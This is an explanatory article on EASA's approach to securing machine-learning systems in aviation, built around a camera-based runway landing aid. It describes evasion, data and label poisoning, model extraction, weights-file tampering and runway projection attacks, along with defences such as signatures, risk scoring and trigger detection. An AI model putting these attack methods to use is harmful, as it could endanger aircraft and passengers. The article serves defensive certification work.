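# Protecting aviation AI systems against attack, from design to retirement

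## What does the security question ask, and what is an aviation AI system?

Securing aviation AI systems means protecting machine-learning software, in aircraft and on the ground, from people who try to make it fail or steal it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, asks developers whether they have taken measures to ensure the "integrity, robustness and overall security" of the system against possible attack over its whole life. This is question G2.d in a checklist at the back of EASA's concept paper on machine learning. The applicant, which is the organisation seeking approval for the product and usually its developer, has to answer it.

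Integrity, robustness and security overlap. EASA defines the integrity of a system as an attribute that lets people rely on it to work correctly on demand, and the integrity of data as the assurance that they have not been lost or altered since collection. If an intruder shifts the labels on a thousand training photographs of runways, the data have lost their integrity, even though every file still opens. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under all foreseeable conditions, which include inputs prepared by an adversary. The agency's glossary gives the example of someone projecting images onto a runway, causing a camera-based landing aid to warn the pilot of an object there. Information security is the preservation of confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability in networks and information systems. A thief who copies a trained model from the developer's server has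 breached its confidentiality, even though the model still works as before. Since integrity is also part of security, an applicant gains little by sorting protective measures into three separate categories.

### Where the question comes from

The checklist began outside aviation. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI issued ethics guidelines based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. The group refined these into seven headings, which EASA calls gears. In order, they cover human control over the system, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups of people, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. In 2020 the group added questions under each heading for developers to ask themselves, called the Assessment List for Trustworthy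 AI (ALTAI). Item G2.d belongs to the second gear, technical robustness and safety.

ALTAI was a non-binding suggestion for every kind of AI, including predictive policing and financial risk analysis, and much of it did not suit an aviation authority. EASA therefore reworded it to fit its remit and the sector's needs. For example, EASA replaced a question about a "stop button" with one about whether the end user can safely override an operation, because a button that aborts the operation is the wrong design for some systems.

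The adapted list enters the approval process through objective ET-01. In the concept paper, an objective is a numbered result that the applicant should achieve. ET-01 calls for an ethics-based assessment of any system that uses machine learning, and EASA suggests that applicants work through the seven gears to perform it. The security question is therefore part of an ethics assessment, but EASA accepts compliance with its technical objectives as the answer to the whole of the second gear, including this question. Beside G2.d it lists objective IS-02, under which the applicant documents how it will mitigate the security risks specific to machine learning.

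### What the concept paper covers

The concept paper is non-binding guidance that anticipates later rules. Its second issue applies to safety-related machine learning in aircraft systems, flight operations, air traffic management, maintenance, training and aerodromes. EASA excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and any model that keeps learning in service. The model must be "frozen" at approval. This helps security because an attacker cannot retrain a frozen model by showing it strange scenes in flight, and can alter it only before approval or through an update.

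The agency sorts AI applications by how much authority people give them. At Level 1 the system gathers or analyses information (Level 1A) or supports a choice (Level 1B), and the human makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 the system may select and carry out actions itself, while the human keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. The division of tasks is fixed at Level 2A (cooperation), but human and machine can change it as they go at Level 2B (collaboration). EASA (2024) presented this human-AI teaming as the main addition to its earlier guidance when it released the second issue in March. The paper does not cover Level 3, in which the machine has full authority. If an attacker causes a false output at Level 1, it does harm only if a person believes it, whereas at Level 2 the aircraft may already be acting on it when the person notices.

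### A landing aid that watches the runway

The cases that EASA works through include the Visual Landing System of Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The system is for light general aviation aircraft using hard-surface runways by day in good visibility. Its only external sensor is a high-resolution, forward-facing camera on the aircraft's nose.

The landing aid has three parts: a camera, a processing unit and a cockpit display. The processing unit prepares the camera's images, passes them to a neural network that locates the runway, and then filters the results over time with conventional software. The pilot selects a runway, or the system takes one from the flight plan. Once the final descent begins, the display shows how far the aircraft is to the side of the intended glide path and how far above or below it, much as a radio-based instrument landing system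 does. Each output comes with an uncertainty estimate and a flag that marks it as valid or not. The functional breakdown also includes GPS and terrain data from other aircraft systems, so an attacker has more than one input to target.

EASA classes the system as Level 1A because the pilot flies the aircraft throughout. The display includes an enlarged picture of the runway, marked where the network has placed the corners. If the marks match the runway's actual corners, the guidance is accurate, and the pilot can see this at a glance. Coupling the system to an autopilot would remove much of that check and raise the level to 2 or higher. Daedalean has discussed this option but did not include it in the flight tests.

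A wrong output can still do harm. If the network places the runway nearer than it is, the computed path ends short of the threshold, and a pilot who trusts the display descends too low. If the guidance disappears close to the ground, the pilot may have to break off the landing. Looking through the windscreen is the best defence against both failures, but this defence weakens as pilots come to rely on the display.

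### How a machine-learning component is made

The landing aid learns to recognise a runway from data instead of following a rule that someone wrote. Unlike ordinary software, a machine-learning system gets its function from data as well as code, so anyone who can change the data can change the function. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes development as a W-shaped process, adapted from the V-shaped cycle that aviation engineers already use. That process covers the component's development, but its whole life has seven stages: design, data, training, installation, operation, update and retirement.

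During design, engineers decide what the component must do and where its boundaries lie. EASA calls this bounded unit an AI/ML constituent. It consists of the item that contains the model and the conventional software or hardware that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. An AI-based system is any system with at least one such constituent, and most of the rest of the system is ordinary avionics.

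Engineers also define the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the constituent must work. For the landing aid, it covers altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus the brightness and contrast of the camera image. The ODD gives the expected distribution of these values as well as their limits, because the developer will judge the training data against it. As Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, carmakers use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole system, which are called the operational domain in aviation.

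In the data stage, the team collects images that cover the ODD, and people mark the four corners of the runway in each one. These marks are the labels that the network will learn to reproduce. Reviewers check them by statistical sampling and against other data sources. The team then divides the images into training, validation and test sets, making sure that the validation and test sets both include runways that are not in the training set. At Daedalean, separate groups prepare the test set and the other two sets, and the developers have no access to the test set while they work.

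Training turns the data into a model. For an image *x*, *f*(*x*) gives the true positions of the runway corners. No programmer can write out *f*, but each labelled image supplies a pair (*x*, *f*(*x*) + *δ*), where *δ* is the small error made by the person who marked the corners. The training algorithm searches for a function *f̂* that approximates *f*. It feeds an image to the network, uses a cost function to measure how far the output is from the label, adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the cost, and repeats this over the whole training set. The team uses the validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers, and only then runs the chosen model on the test set to measure how it performs on images that were not used to develop it.

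Installation changes the model again. The computer in the aircraft usually differs from the cluster of graphics processors used for training, so engineers convert the trained model into what EASA calls the inference model. They may remove connections that contribute little, or store the weights with fewer digits. Either step can slightly alter the outputs. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the performance guarantees still hold on the aircraft's computer, so the developer has to test the converted model on that hardware.

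In operation, the model computes outputs from live images with its weights fixed, and the system records data that help the developer check whether the assumptions of the ODD still hold. An update sends the component back through some or all of the earlier stages, which reopens the opportunities for attack at those stages. After retirement, copies of the weights and the training data remain until someone deletes them.

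### Certification and assurance levels

Certification is the authority's finding that a product meets the applicable requirements, and a safety-critical system must have it before entering service. The authority sets the requirements and publishes acceptable means of compliance, which are methods an applicant can use to show that it has met them. These methods draw on the industry standards ARP4754 for system development, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. An applicant who follows an accepted method knows in advance what evidence to produce.

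The standards fall short for neural networks because they depend on engineers being able to trace each piece of behaviour back to a written requirement, which they cannot do with a network's weights. EASA proposes to fill this gap with learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the data and the learning process, and that the model performs well on new inputs. The method is still new, and Werner and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no certification process for AI-based systems in aviation yet existed.

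The worse a failure would be, the more evidence the applicant must provide. Safety engineers grade failure conditions as Minor, Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic, and use the grade to set an assurance level. For airborne equipment, level A is the strictest. Air traffic systems use their own scales. EASA will at first accept only constituents that contain no item at level A or B, because experience is limited. For models that learned from unlabelled data, the limit is level D.

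The landing aid is close to this limit. EASA assumes in its discussion of the case that the system can contribute to failure conditions up to Hazardous, which established practice pairs with level B. An applicant could not rely on the network alone for the whole function. Other parts of the system, or the pilot, would have to catch the network's dangerous errors.

### Why an attacker differs from a random fault

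Safety assessment deals in probabilities. A component fails at some rate per flight hour, and the fault does not choose its moment. For a neural network EASA suggests a way to obtain a comparable number. The developer measures the error on the data used in development (*E*in), estimates how much worse the model may do on new data (the generalisation gap), and from the two derives the expected error in operation:

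*E*out = the average error of *f̂*(*x*) over images *x* drawn from the distribution that the ODD describes.

This figure, with suitable margins, goes into the estimate of how often the constituent will fail. The agency cautions that such errors are averages and acknowledges that the link between probability in machine learning and probability in safety analysis needs more research.

The average error is a fair guide as long as nobody chooses the images. Suppose the landing aid badly misplaces the runway in one image out of 100,000. Haze, glare and sensor noise will produce such an image about that often. An attacker can find or create one by searching for a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output. The chance of failure on the attacked approach may then be close to 1, even though *E*out is unchanged.

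Attacks can weaken other safeguards in the same way. If two copies of a component each fail once in 100,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion cases. But a picture on the tarmac that causes an error in one network may well cause the same error in its copy. EASA tells applicants to check that redundant items have uncorrelated errors, but a check on ordinary data cannot show whether this holds for inputs designed by an attacker. Filtering over successive frames removes intermittent errors but does little against one that persists for the whole approach. A monitor that checks the limits of the ODD may also fail to detect the attack, since altitude, weather, brightness and contrast can all be normal at the time.

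Protection against an input chosen by an attacker requires a claim about the worst case. The concept paper makes such a claim when it defines a stable model as one where, for small positive numbers *δ* and *ε*, ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < *ε* whenever ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < *δ*. This means that no small change to the input, whoever makes it, may change the output by much, which is far harder to establish than an average. Each image in the landing aid has 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, or 786,432 numbers that an attacker might vary. The change made by a projection on the runway also may not be small, in which case the definition does not cover it.

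A measured failure rate stays useful for years if the equipment and its conditions stay the same, but a security assessment can become outdated as attackers learn and share their methods. EASA warns that the initial protection of a machine-learning application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology.

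## How does aviation certify a system against deliberate attack?

Since 2020, EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes have included a rule on deliberate electronic attacks, CS 25.1319. The rule covers intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEIs), in which a person acts on an aircraft's systems without permission through its data or electronic interfaces, for example by planting malware, forging data or misusing a maintenance connection. *CS-25 Amendment 25* requires the applicant to protect equipment, systems and networks, separately and in relation to each other, from IUEIs that could harm the safety of the aeroplane. The applicant must identify and assess the security risks, mitigate them "as necessary", and supply procedures that keep the protections working in service.

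EASA's explanatory notes limit this duty to breaches that affect the safety and airworthiness of the aeroplane. A device that handles passengers' credit cards therefore falls outside certification, even though the airline has good reason to protect it. The words "as necessary" mean that the applicant chooses the measures.

The rule formalised existing practice, since EASA had already imposed special conditions on security in individual projects. EASA had also considered the recommendations of a US advisory group in which it took part, according to its replies to comments on the draft (*CRD to NPA 2019-01*). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still using special conditions in June 2026 because it had not finished its own rule (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

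The word "electronic" is hard to apply to a camera-based system. Someone who replaces the landing aid's software clearly commits an IUEI, but someone who projects a picture onto the runway touches no electronic interface, and the camera works normally. DO-356, one of the supporting standards, excludes physical attacks, according to its GlobalSpec catalogue entry, which refers readers to aviation security rules instead. An applicant who read the older texts strictly could leave out the projector attack. EASA closes this gap for machine learning in objective IS-01 of the concept paper, where it suggests that applicants consider inputs prepared by an attacker.

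### The guidance and its standards

Most of the detail is in EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020). It describes one acceptable way to comply, and an applicant may propose another. It applies to new aircraft, engines and propellers, and to changes to them. It also applies to equipment approved under a European Technical Standard Order (ETSO), which lets a manufacturer get a unit approved separately from any particular aircraft.

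AMC 20-42 relies on standards that two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA in the United States, publish as equivalent pairs. ED-202A/DO-326A defines the activities an applicant carries out and the evidence they produce. ED-203A/DO-356A provides methods for those activities, including ways to rate an attack. ED-204/DO-355 covers aircraft in service.

EASA's guidance has not caught up with the latest standards. EUROCAE's *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024) replaced ED-202A in October 2024. The main changes are to change impact analysis, in which an applicant works out how a modification affects security, and they include a new questionnaire for it. In September 2025 EASA told the joint EUROCAE and RTCA committee that it was updating AMC 20-42 to recognise ED-202B but had no release date, according to minutes from RTCA (2025). ED-202A was still the recognised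 version on 30 July 2026, judging by a post on EASA's community site, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026).

The methods standard remains at revision A. In June 2025 the committee dropped a smaller amendment in favour of a full revision B (RTCA, 2025), which was on the agenda for the June 2026 meeting (RTCA, 2026). For now, applicants can consult EUROCAE's *ER-042 Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026), which answers common questions about the methods without changing what counts as compliance.

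CS 25.1319 does not apply to the landing aid, which is for light aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* covers threat identification, security measures, risk assessment and documentation for normal-category aeroplanes. EASA intends to recognise it for the lowest three of the four levels in that category. Suppose the developer also wants to sell the landing aid for larger aircraft and therefore follows AMC 20-42.

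### From the security perimeter to an attack

AMC 20-42 centres on the product information security risk assessment (PISRA). The applicant first describes the security environment, which includes the product's connections and any assumptions about outside organisations and their procedures. The boundary between the product and this environment is the security perimeter.

The landing aid's camera, processing unit and display lie inside the perimeter. Information crosses it through the camera lens, the links that bring in GPS data, terrain data and the flight plan, and the port that a technician uses to install new software or weights. The technician's laptop, the developer's servers and the runway lie outside. The developer must state what it assumes about them, such as that only authorised staff can reach the port. If an operator doesn't meet an assumption, any protection that depends on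 it may fail. According to RTCA's record of the June 2025 meeting, Boeing acknowledged that many assumptions made about operators during product development had never been validated, but it was taking steps to correct this.

The next task is to list the assets, which are the functions and data that could affect safety if someone altered or disabled them. They include the network's weights, the conventional software around the network, the terrain data and the flag that marks the guidance as valid. The enlarged picture of the runway is also an asset because the pilot uses it to check the guidance.

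The developer then identifies threat conditions, the unsafe states that an attack could cause. The landing aid has at least two: guidance that disappears close to the ground, and guidance that is wrong but still marked as valid. A threat scenario describes how an attacker could cause one of these conditions.

In one such scenario, an attacker infects the maintenance laptop with malware that replaces a weights file awaiting installation. A technician loads the file at the next update, and the new weights make the network place the runway slightly nearer than it is. On a later approach, the display guides the pilot below the correct path, and the pilot may not notice because the marks on the runway picture are almost right.

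Attackers could plausibly get in through maintenance equipment. In December 2025, airlines told the committee that they struggled to secure ground support equipment because it lacked hardening and access control and had end-of-life vulnerabilities, according to minutes from RTCA (2026). Three months earlier, Delta had pointed out that the requirements covered delivery from supplier to airline well but left a gap between airline and aircraft, including in the controls on data loaders, RTCA noted.

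### How severity and difficulty combine

The severity rating comes from the safety assessment. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that in conventional certification, engineers use a functional hazard assessment to establish how severe the loss of a function would be. Security engineers can use the same scale, since hitting the ground short of the runway is equally serious whether a fault or an intruder caused it. For illustration, the scenario can be rated Hazardous, the worst grade that EASA assumes for the landing aid.

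Since an attack has no failure rate to measure, the developer rates how difficult it is instead. Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, describes three factors:

- The preparation the attack needs, from public information to insider knowledge.
- The window of opportunity, which may always be open or may exist only in certain flight modes.
- The means of execution, from a layperson with standard tools to an expert with custom-built ones.

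The resulting protection score runs from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). If each factor contributes up to 10 points, which is an illustrative split, the score for one attack path is:

*P* = preparation + window of opportunity + execution

An attacker can choose the easiest path, so the path with the lowest *P* determines how well the landing aid resists the threat condition. The developer has to consider every path, including those that pass through several systems.

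Without special protection, the weights-file attack might have a protection score of 9. The attacker can learn the file format from a second-hand unit (3 points), can infect the laptop at almost any time (2 points), and needs some skill in machine learning but only ordinary tools (4 points). A higher score means a lower level of threat. The table below shows an illustrative way to combine this score with severity.

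| Severity | Very high threat (*P* 0–5) | High threat (*P* 6–12) | Moderate threat (*P* 13–19) | Low threat (*P* 20–25) | Very low threat (*P* 26–30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Major | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Hazardous | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
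| Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

At 9 points the scenario is a high threat, and because its outcome is Hazardous, the risk is unacceptable. The risk from the same attack would be acceptable if the worst outcome were Minor. The developer can therefore reduce the risk by making the attack harder or its consequences less severe, for example with an independent warning that the aircraft is too low.

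Acceptable risk varies by product, so no single table suits them all. EASA's AMC 20-42 gives the example of a threat condition with a potential Major effect. This may be unacceptable for a large aeroplane certified under CS-25, depending on the level of threat and the scenario, but the same safety risk may be acceptable for a large rotorcraft certified under CS-29.

Scores also become outdated as attackers acquire better tools. The committee discussed this problem in relation to SAE International's *811P2 Commercial Aircraft Information Security, Part 2, Risk Assessment Methodology* (2026), a method for airlines' ground systems that connect to aircraft. The method bases the likelihood of a threat on what attackers can do now and does not allow for advances in technology. According to RTCA's minutes, this is because airlines must repeat the assessment every six months. An aircraft design may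 stay in service for decades, so its developer has more reason to leave a margin for such advances.

### Measures and security assurance levels

Because the risk is unacceptable, the developer needs protective measures, such as a digital signature. The developer signs each package of software and weights with a secret key, and the landing aid checks the signature before installing anything. If malware changes even one weight, the check fails and the landing aid rejects the package. According to RTCA, committee members stressed in June 2025 that loadable software needs this kind of cryptographic check, and noted that older equipment might need a check outside the aircraft. The landing aid is a new design and can run the check itself.

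The developer also restricts who can use the laptop and how it connects to other networks. The attacker must now steal the signing key or bypass the check. The revised illustrative scores are 9 for preparation, 5 for the window of opportunity and 8 for execution, totaling 22. The threat level is now low, which is acceptable for a Hazardous condition.

That score assumes the signature check works even when someone is trying to defeat it. The security assurance level (SAL) sets how much evidence the developer needs to show this. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024) describes SALs as a way to minimise vulnerabilities in a system's architecture, development, implementation and verification. The levels run from 1 to 3, with 0 where no assurance is necessary, and each corresponds to specific objectives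 in ED-203A. For example, the developer could assign SAL 2 to the signature check and reserve SAL 3 for measures against Catastrophic conditions.

A SAL concerns resistance to attack, while the assurance level set by the safety assessment concerns errors made in development. The two can conflict when a security measure with a high SAL runs on equipment with a low safety level, because a weakness elsewhere in the equipment might let an attacker bypass the measure. According to RTCA, the FAA's position in September 2025 was that the applicant should describe how the protections prevent such a bypass, maintain isolation and stop an attack from spreading to the rest of the aircraft. This could affect the landing aid because EASA has set an initial limit on the safety levels of machine-learning constituents.

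Under AMC 20-42, an equipment supplier can include security measures with their own SALs in an ETSO unit, but the credit for them depends on the risk assessment of the whole product. According to RTCA, EASA conceded in December 2025 that this credit is difficult to obtain because many of the objectives apply at aircraft level, and it invited industry to propose solutions. For example, the landing aid's developer can show that its signature check works, but it needs the aircraft manufacturer to show that attackers can't bypass the check through another system.

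AMC 20-42 then calls for verification through analysis, security-oriented robustness testing, inspections and reviews, and, where necessary, refutation testing, which examines the system from an adversary's point of view. Testers might try to install a package with one altered weight, a package signed with the wrong key, and an old but genuine package with a known defect. If the old package installs, an attacker doesn't need the secret key, so the developer has to lower the protection score and improve the measure.

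The standards give limited guidance on how much testing is enough. Daniel Nguyen of Boeing told the June 2025 meeting that ED-203A lacked the detail needed for compliance and that suppliers and manufacturers followed inconsistent practices. RTCA's *WG 72 Plenary meeting joint SC 216 Meeting Minutes 4 September 2025* (2025) records a later suggestion to add an appendix on refutation testing to revision B.

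The developer repeats the assessment until every remaining risk is acceptable. The justification for certification must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and how the operator will keep them that way, for example by protecting cryptographic keys.

### Air traffic and ground systems

Ground systems do not go through aircraft certification, and their exposure to attack is different. For example, someone attacking a neural network that predicts aircraft paths for air traffic controllers does not need access to an aircraft, and the window of opportunity lasts as long as the system runs. One wrong output can affect several flights. A developer could still use the same method to rate the attack, but would have to identify the consequences from how controllers use the prediction.

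In its concept paper, EASA accepts that the activities and documents may differ outside airworthiness. Applicants must still assess and mitigate the risks and verify the mitigation, and they can use the principles of AMC 20-42 until EASA issues dedicated guidance. In the United States, the FAA authorises the security of ground systems through a process separate from aircraft certification. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that both processes align with all the key federal and industry practices it had identified.

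EUROCAE's ED-205A is a process standard for the security certification and declaration of air traffic management and air navigation ground systems. Its first edition, ED-205, dates from 2019. EUROCAE's table of cybersecurity standards also lists guidance on air traffic security policy and a toolkit for managing security risks. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a US trade body, claimed in February 2024 that there was no cybersecurity equivalent for ground software developed under DO-278A/ED-109A, which is roughly the air traffic counterpart of DO-178, the standard for airborne software. The AIA's claim is too broad if it refers to ground systems in general.

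The AIA's claim is more persuasive for individual applications. ED-205A deals with the system, whereas DO-278A sets how rigorously a team develops a piece of software. A supplier can have a process for getting a ground system approved but no agreed scale of security rigour for the program it is writing. The AIA warned that the standards then being prepared to support Part-IS, the EU rules on information security in aviation organisations, would not apply to developing individual applications.

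### Assumptions that machine learning upsets

The signature in the landing aid example protects the weights on their way from the developer to the aircraft. But if someone altered the training images before then, the developer would unknowingly train and sign a corrupted model, and the aircraft would accept it. Training data lie outside the aircraft's security perimeter, so an assessment that lists only the assets on board will miss them.

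The AIA argued that existing standards might help to secure a machine-learning application on the aircraft, but that the guidance of the time offered no protection against data poisoning. EASA responded in the concept paper by including data sets in the risk assessment under objective IS-01. Its formal rules are less advanced. RTCA recorded that in December 2025 the agency told the committee that its proposed AI rules did not cover cybersecurity, and that it was considering how to adapt the security guidance, particularly for the data sets used in modelling. Anup Raje of Honeywell said in June 2025 that the existing documents did not adequately address ordinary aviation databases either.

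A second assumption is that engineers can trace a system's behaviour to written requirements. In conventional software, a reviewer who finds a function that no requirement explains has reason to suspect an error or a backdoor. Engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights to requirements in this way, so a reviewer who reads the weights cannot tell whether a response to a certain runway marking came from ordinary training images or from an attacker.

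This also makes it harder to satisfy AMC 20-42, which requires the applicant to end with systems that have no identifiable vulnerabilities, or to show that nobody can exploit the vulnerabilities to cause an unacceptable effect. A network that processes camera images can rarely meet the first condition, because a determined search is likely to find an input that produces a wrong output. An attacker with a copy of the model can run this search away from the aircraft for as long as it takes. The window of opportunity then limits only the final step, when the attacker presents the input to a real aircraft. The developer has to rely on restricting access to the model and limiting the effect of a wrong output.

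The third assumption is that engineers can repair a weakness once they find it. If testers discover a flaw in the signature check, a programmer can correct the relevant lines, analyse what the change affects and repeat the necessary tests. A network's sensitivity to a pattern, however, is spread across many weights. The developer can retrain the network with examples of that pattern, but this may alter its behaviour on unrelated approaches and create new weaknesses. A small security fix can therefore require the developer to retest the whole model, and the original problem may remain.

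EASA acknowledges in the concept paper that the security of machine learning is still under study and that no commonly recognised measure has proved effective in all cases. It therefore wants designers to make these systems resilient and able to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. If further training does not make the risk acceptable, the developer has to change the system around the network or restrict its use.

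## What does each checklist question on attack demand as evidence?

EASA's checklist has six questions about attack, G2.a to G2.f. A developer could answer most of them in one word, because the European expert group wrote the original list for self-evaluation. EASA links each question to objectives in the concept paper or to existing security guidance and rules, and briefly explains the link. The evidence an applicant must produce depends more on the linked text than on the question.

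Most of the links lead to three information security objectives. Under IS-01 the applicant finds the risks, under IS-02 it documents how it will reduce them, and under IS-03 it checks that the protections work.

### The three security objectives

IS-01 applies to each AI-based system and its data sets. The applicant should identify the information security risks that affect safety, and identify and address the specific threats that come with machine learning. EASA suggests considering three kinds of attack:

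- Evasion, in which the attacker looks for small changes to the model's input that cause large changes in its output.
- Poisoning, in which the attacker alters data to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Oracle attacks, in which the attacker sends the model a series of carefully chosen inputs and observes the outputs.

A rival could use an oracle attack to copy a company's model, and EASA warns that the attacker also gains insights that help in designing more harmful attacks. For a longer list of threats, EASA refers applicants to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

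For the landing aid, the evidence for IS-01 is a set of extra threat scenarios in the risk assessment that AMC 20-42 already requires. One might describe a labelling contractor who shifts the marked runway corners, another a projector beside the runway, and a third someone who buys a second-hand unit and feeds it images on a workbench. Each scenario needs a severity and a protection score, as the weights-file attack did.

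Under IS-02, the applicant should document its approach to mitigating the machine-learning risks it has identified. EASA suggests adding security controls specific to machine learning to those already in place, and again refers to ENISA for a list. EASA notes that some of these controls appear to align with its learning assurance objectives, so one activity may serve both purposes.

This saves work, but the applicant has to check that an activity designed to find mistakes also finds sabotage. Suppose the landing aid has 100,000 training images and reviewers check the labels on a random sample of 1,000. If careless marking has spoiled 2% of the labels, the sample will contain about 20 bad ones and the reviewers will notice the problem. An attacker who alters only 50 labels has better odds. Each altered image has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the sample contains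 at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The sample would miss the attack entirely about three times in five. The sampling report could therefore be good evidence of label quality but poor evidence of protection against poisoning.

Under IS-03, the applicant should validate and verify that the controls reduce the identified risks to an acceptable level. Validation checks whether a control suits the threat, and verification checks whether it meets its specification. For example, a signature check on the weights file may pass every verification test and still be the wrong control for poisoned training data.

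EASA expects this checking to be part of the ordinary verification steps of development and to depend on the threat. For poisoning, for example, the applicant could use STRIP, which looks for hidden triggers by mixing inputs together and observing how the output changes. For evasion, EASA points to the adversarial cases in its guidance on robustness testing under objective LM-13.

### What would answer each question

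The table lists the six questions in short form, EASA's links, and documents that the landing aid's developer could submit. These documents are only examples, since EASA does not prescribe a format.

| Item | Question | EASA's link | Evidence for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2.a | Could faults, attacks or misuse make the system cause harm? | SA-01, IS-01 | Safety assessment and security risk assessment with matching severity ratings |
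| G2.b | Does the system comply with information security requirements and the applicable standards? | IS-01, IS-02 | List of requirements and standards, with the edition of each and the document that shows compliance |
| G2.c | How exposed is the system to cyberattacks, and of what kinds? | IS-01, plus ORG-02 for kinds of attack | Diagram of entry points, and threat scenarios with protection scores |
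| G2.d | Are measures in place to protect the system over its life cycle? | IS-02 | Mitigation plan that connects each risk to a measure, an owner and a test |
| G2.e | Did the developer red-team or penetration-test the system? | IS-03, security guidance such as AMC 20-42 | Test plan, full results and retests after repairs |
| G2.f | Do end users know how long security cover and updates will last? | AMC 20-42 or Part-IS | Stated support period, and a procedure for monitoring threats and issuing notices |

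EASA's own answer to G2.a is always "yes", because any system within the scope of the concept paper could cause harm. Applicants therefore cannot skip the remaining questions by answering "no". The useful evidence is how the harm would occur and how severe it would be. SA-01 requires a safety assessment that covers the aspects specific to machine learning, while IS-01 covers deliberate acts.

The safety and security assessments must give the same failure the same severity rating. For example, safety engineers might assign a Hazardous rating to incorrect guidance that is marked valid, while security engineers rate it Major. An attack with a protection score of 15 would then pass in the security team's table, even though the risk is unacceptable under the correct rating, Hazardous. A reviewer can find such an error by comparing the two documents.

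EASA rewrote G2.b to reflect its own approval system. In the ALTAI version, the question was whether the system had a cybersecurity certificate, for example under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, or complied with specific security standards. In EASA's version, the system has to comply with both information security requirements and the applicable standards. A developer who follows a standard therefore still has to show that the system meets the requirements. Aviation authorities also examine security as part of approving the product, so a general cybersecurity certificate would not be enough.

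The explanation of G2.b also mentions the Part-IS rules for organisations, so the evidence covers the developer as well as its product. Stating only that the landing aid "complies with ED-202" would be inadequate, because it leaves out the edition and the parts that the developer applied.

Question G2.c concerns how exposed the system is. The applicant can express this exposure as a protection score, provided the list of entry points is complete. The list should include the points where information crosses the landing aid's security perimeter, as well as systems outside the aircraft, such as the labelling contractor's computers and the training cluster. EASA links the sub-question on kinds of attack to ORG-02 as well as IS-01, because the organisations responsible for design, production and operation all have risks to assess.

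That sub-question lists data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion, and defines inversion as inferring the model's parameters. Security researchers usually call this model extraction and use "inversion" for reconstructing training data from a model, so an applicant should write down which of these it assessed. The answer also has to cover more than the checklist's three examples, since EASA suggests that organisations consider denial of service too.

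G2.e is the easiest question to answer truthfully without giving useful evidence. A developer that hired testers to attack the maintenance port for a day can report a penetration test, but that test doesn't show whether the system can withstand a picture projected onto the runway. EASA treats both red-teaming and penetration testing as refutation testing, which belongs to the verification strategy under IS-03. The test report should identify the entry points and attacks the testers tried, how long they had, what they knew about the system and which version they attacked. For the landing aid, that version should be the converted model on the aircraft's computer.

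Question G2.f is whether the developer told end users how long security cover and updates would last, with a sub-question on the expected length of time. In its explanation, however, EASA wants the design or operating organisation to monitor how security risks develop and pass the information on, for example to a maintenance organisation. EASA sets no minimum period and links the question to no numbered objective. A developer could monitor threats diligently for five years, then stop and leave operators with an unsupported landing aid for the rest of the aircraft's life. A better answer states the period and what operators must do when it ends, such as disabling the equipment.

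### Related questions elsewhere

G2.h, one of several other items related to attack, covers whether the applicant identified possible threats and their consequences. It links to SA-01 and IS-01. EASA removed ALTAI's examples of design faults, technical faults and environmental threats because they were too specific. The documents for G2.a will largely answer this item, but a sub-question on misuse deserves a separate answer because misuse is not always an attack. For example, a pilot might use the landing aid at night, outside its operational design domain.

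G2.j concerns fault tolerance, for example through a duplicate or parallel system. EASA links it to SA-01 and DA-06. Under DA-06, the applicant describes the preliminary architecture of the AI/ML constituent. The developer can answer with an architecture diagram and an analysis of what each backup catches. For attacks, the analysis must explain why the same input would not also defeat the backup.

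Under G2.k, the applicant needs a way to recognise when a change to the system calls for a new review. This item links to CM-01, on configuration management, and EASA expects a change impact analysis to determine which activities the developer must repeat. If the developer retrains the landing aid to recognise wet runways, for example, the earlier results on adversarial images should count as out of date in the analysis until someone repeats the tests, even if the average error has improved.

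G3.g is listed among the privacy questions but covers non-personal data. EASA links it to IS-01 and IS-02 and explains that the applicant should assess the security risks to such data and install controls. A developer might leave the item blank because runway images reveal little about anyone's private life, but it could cite its record of who can read or alter the landing aid's images and labels.

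Security also comes up in the questions on human control. EASA's links for G1.j, which covers the procedure for overriding the system, include IS-01. If an attacker could stop the pilot from switching off the guidance, the override would fail when the pilot needed it.

### How the demands scale

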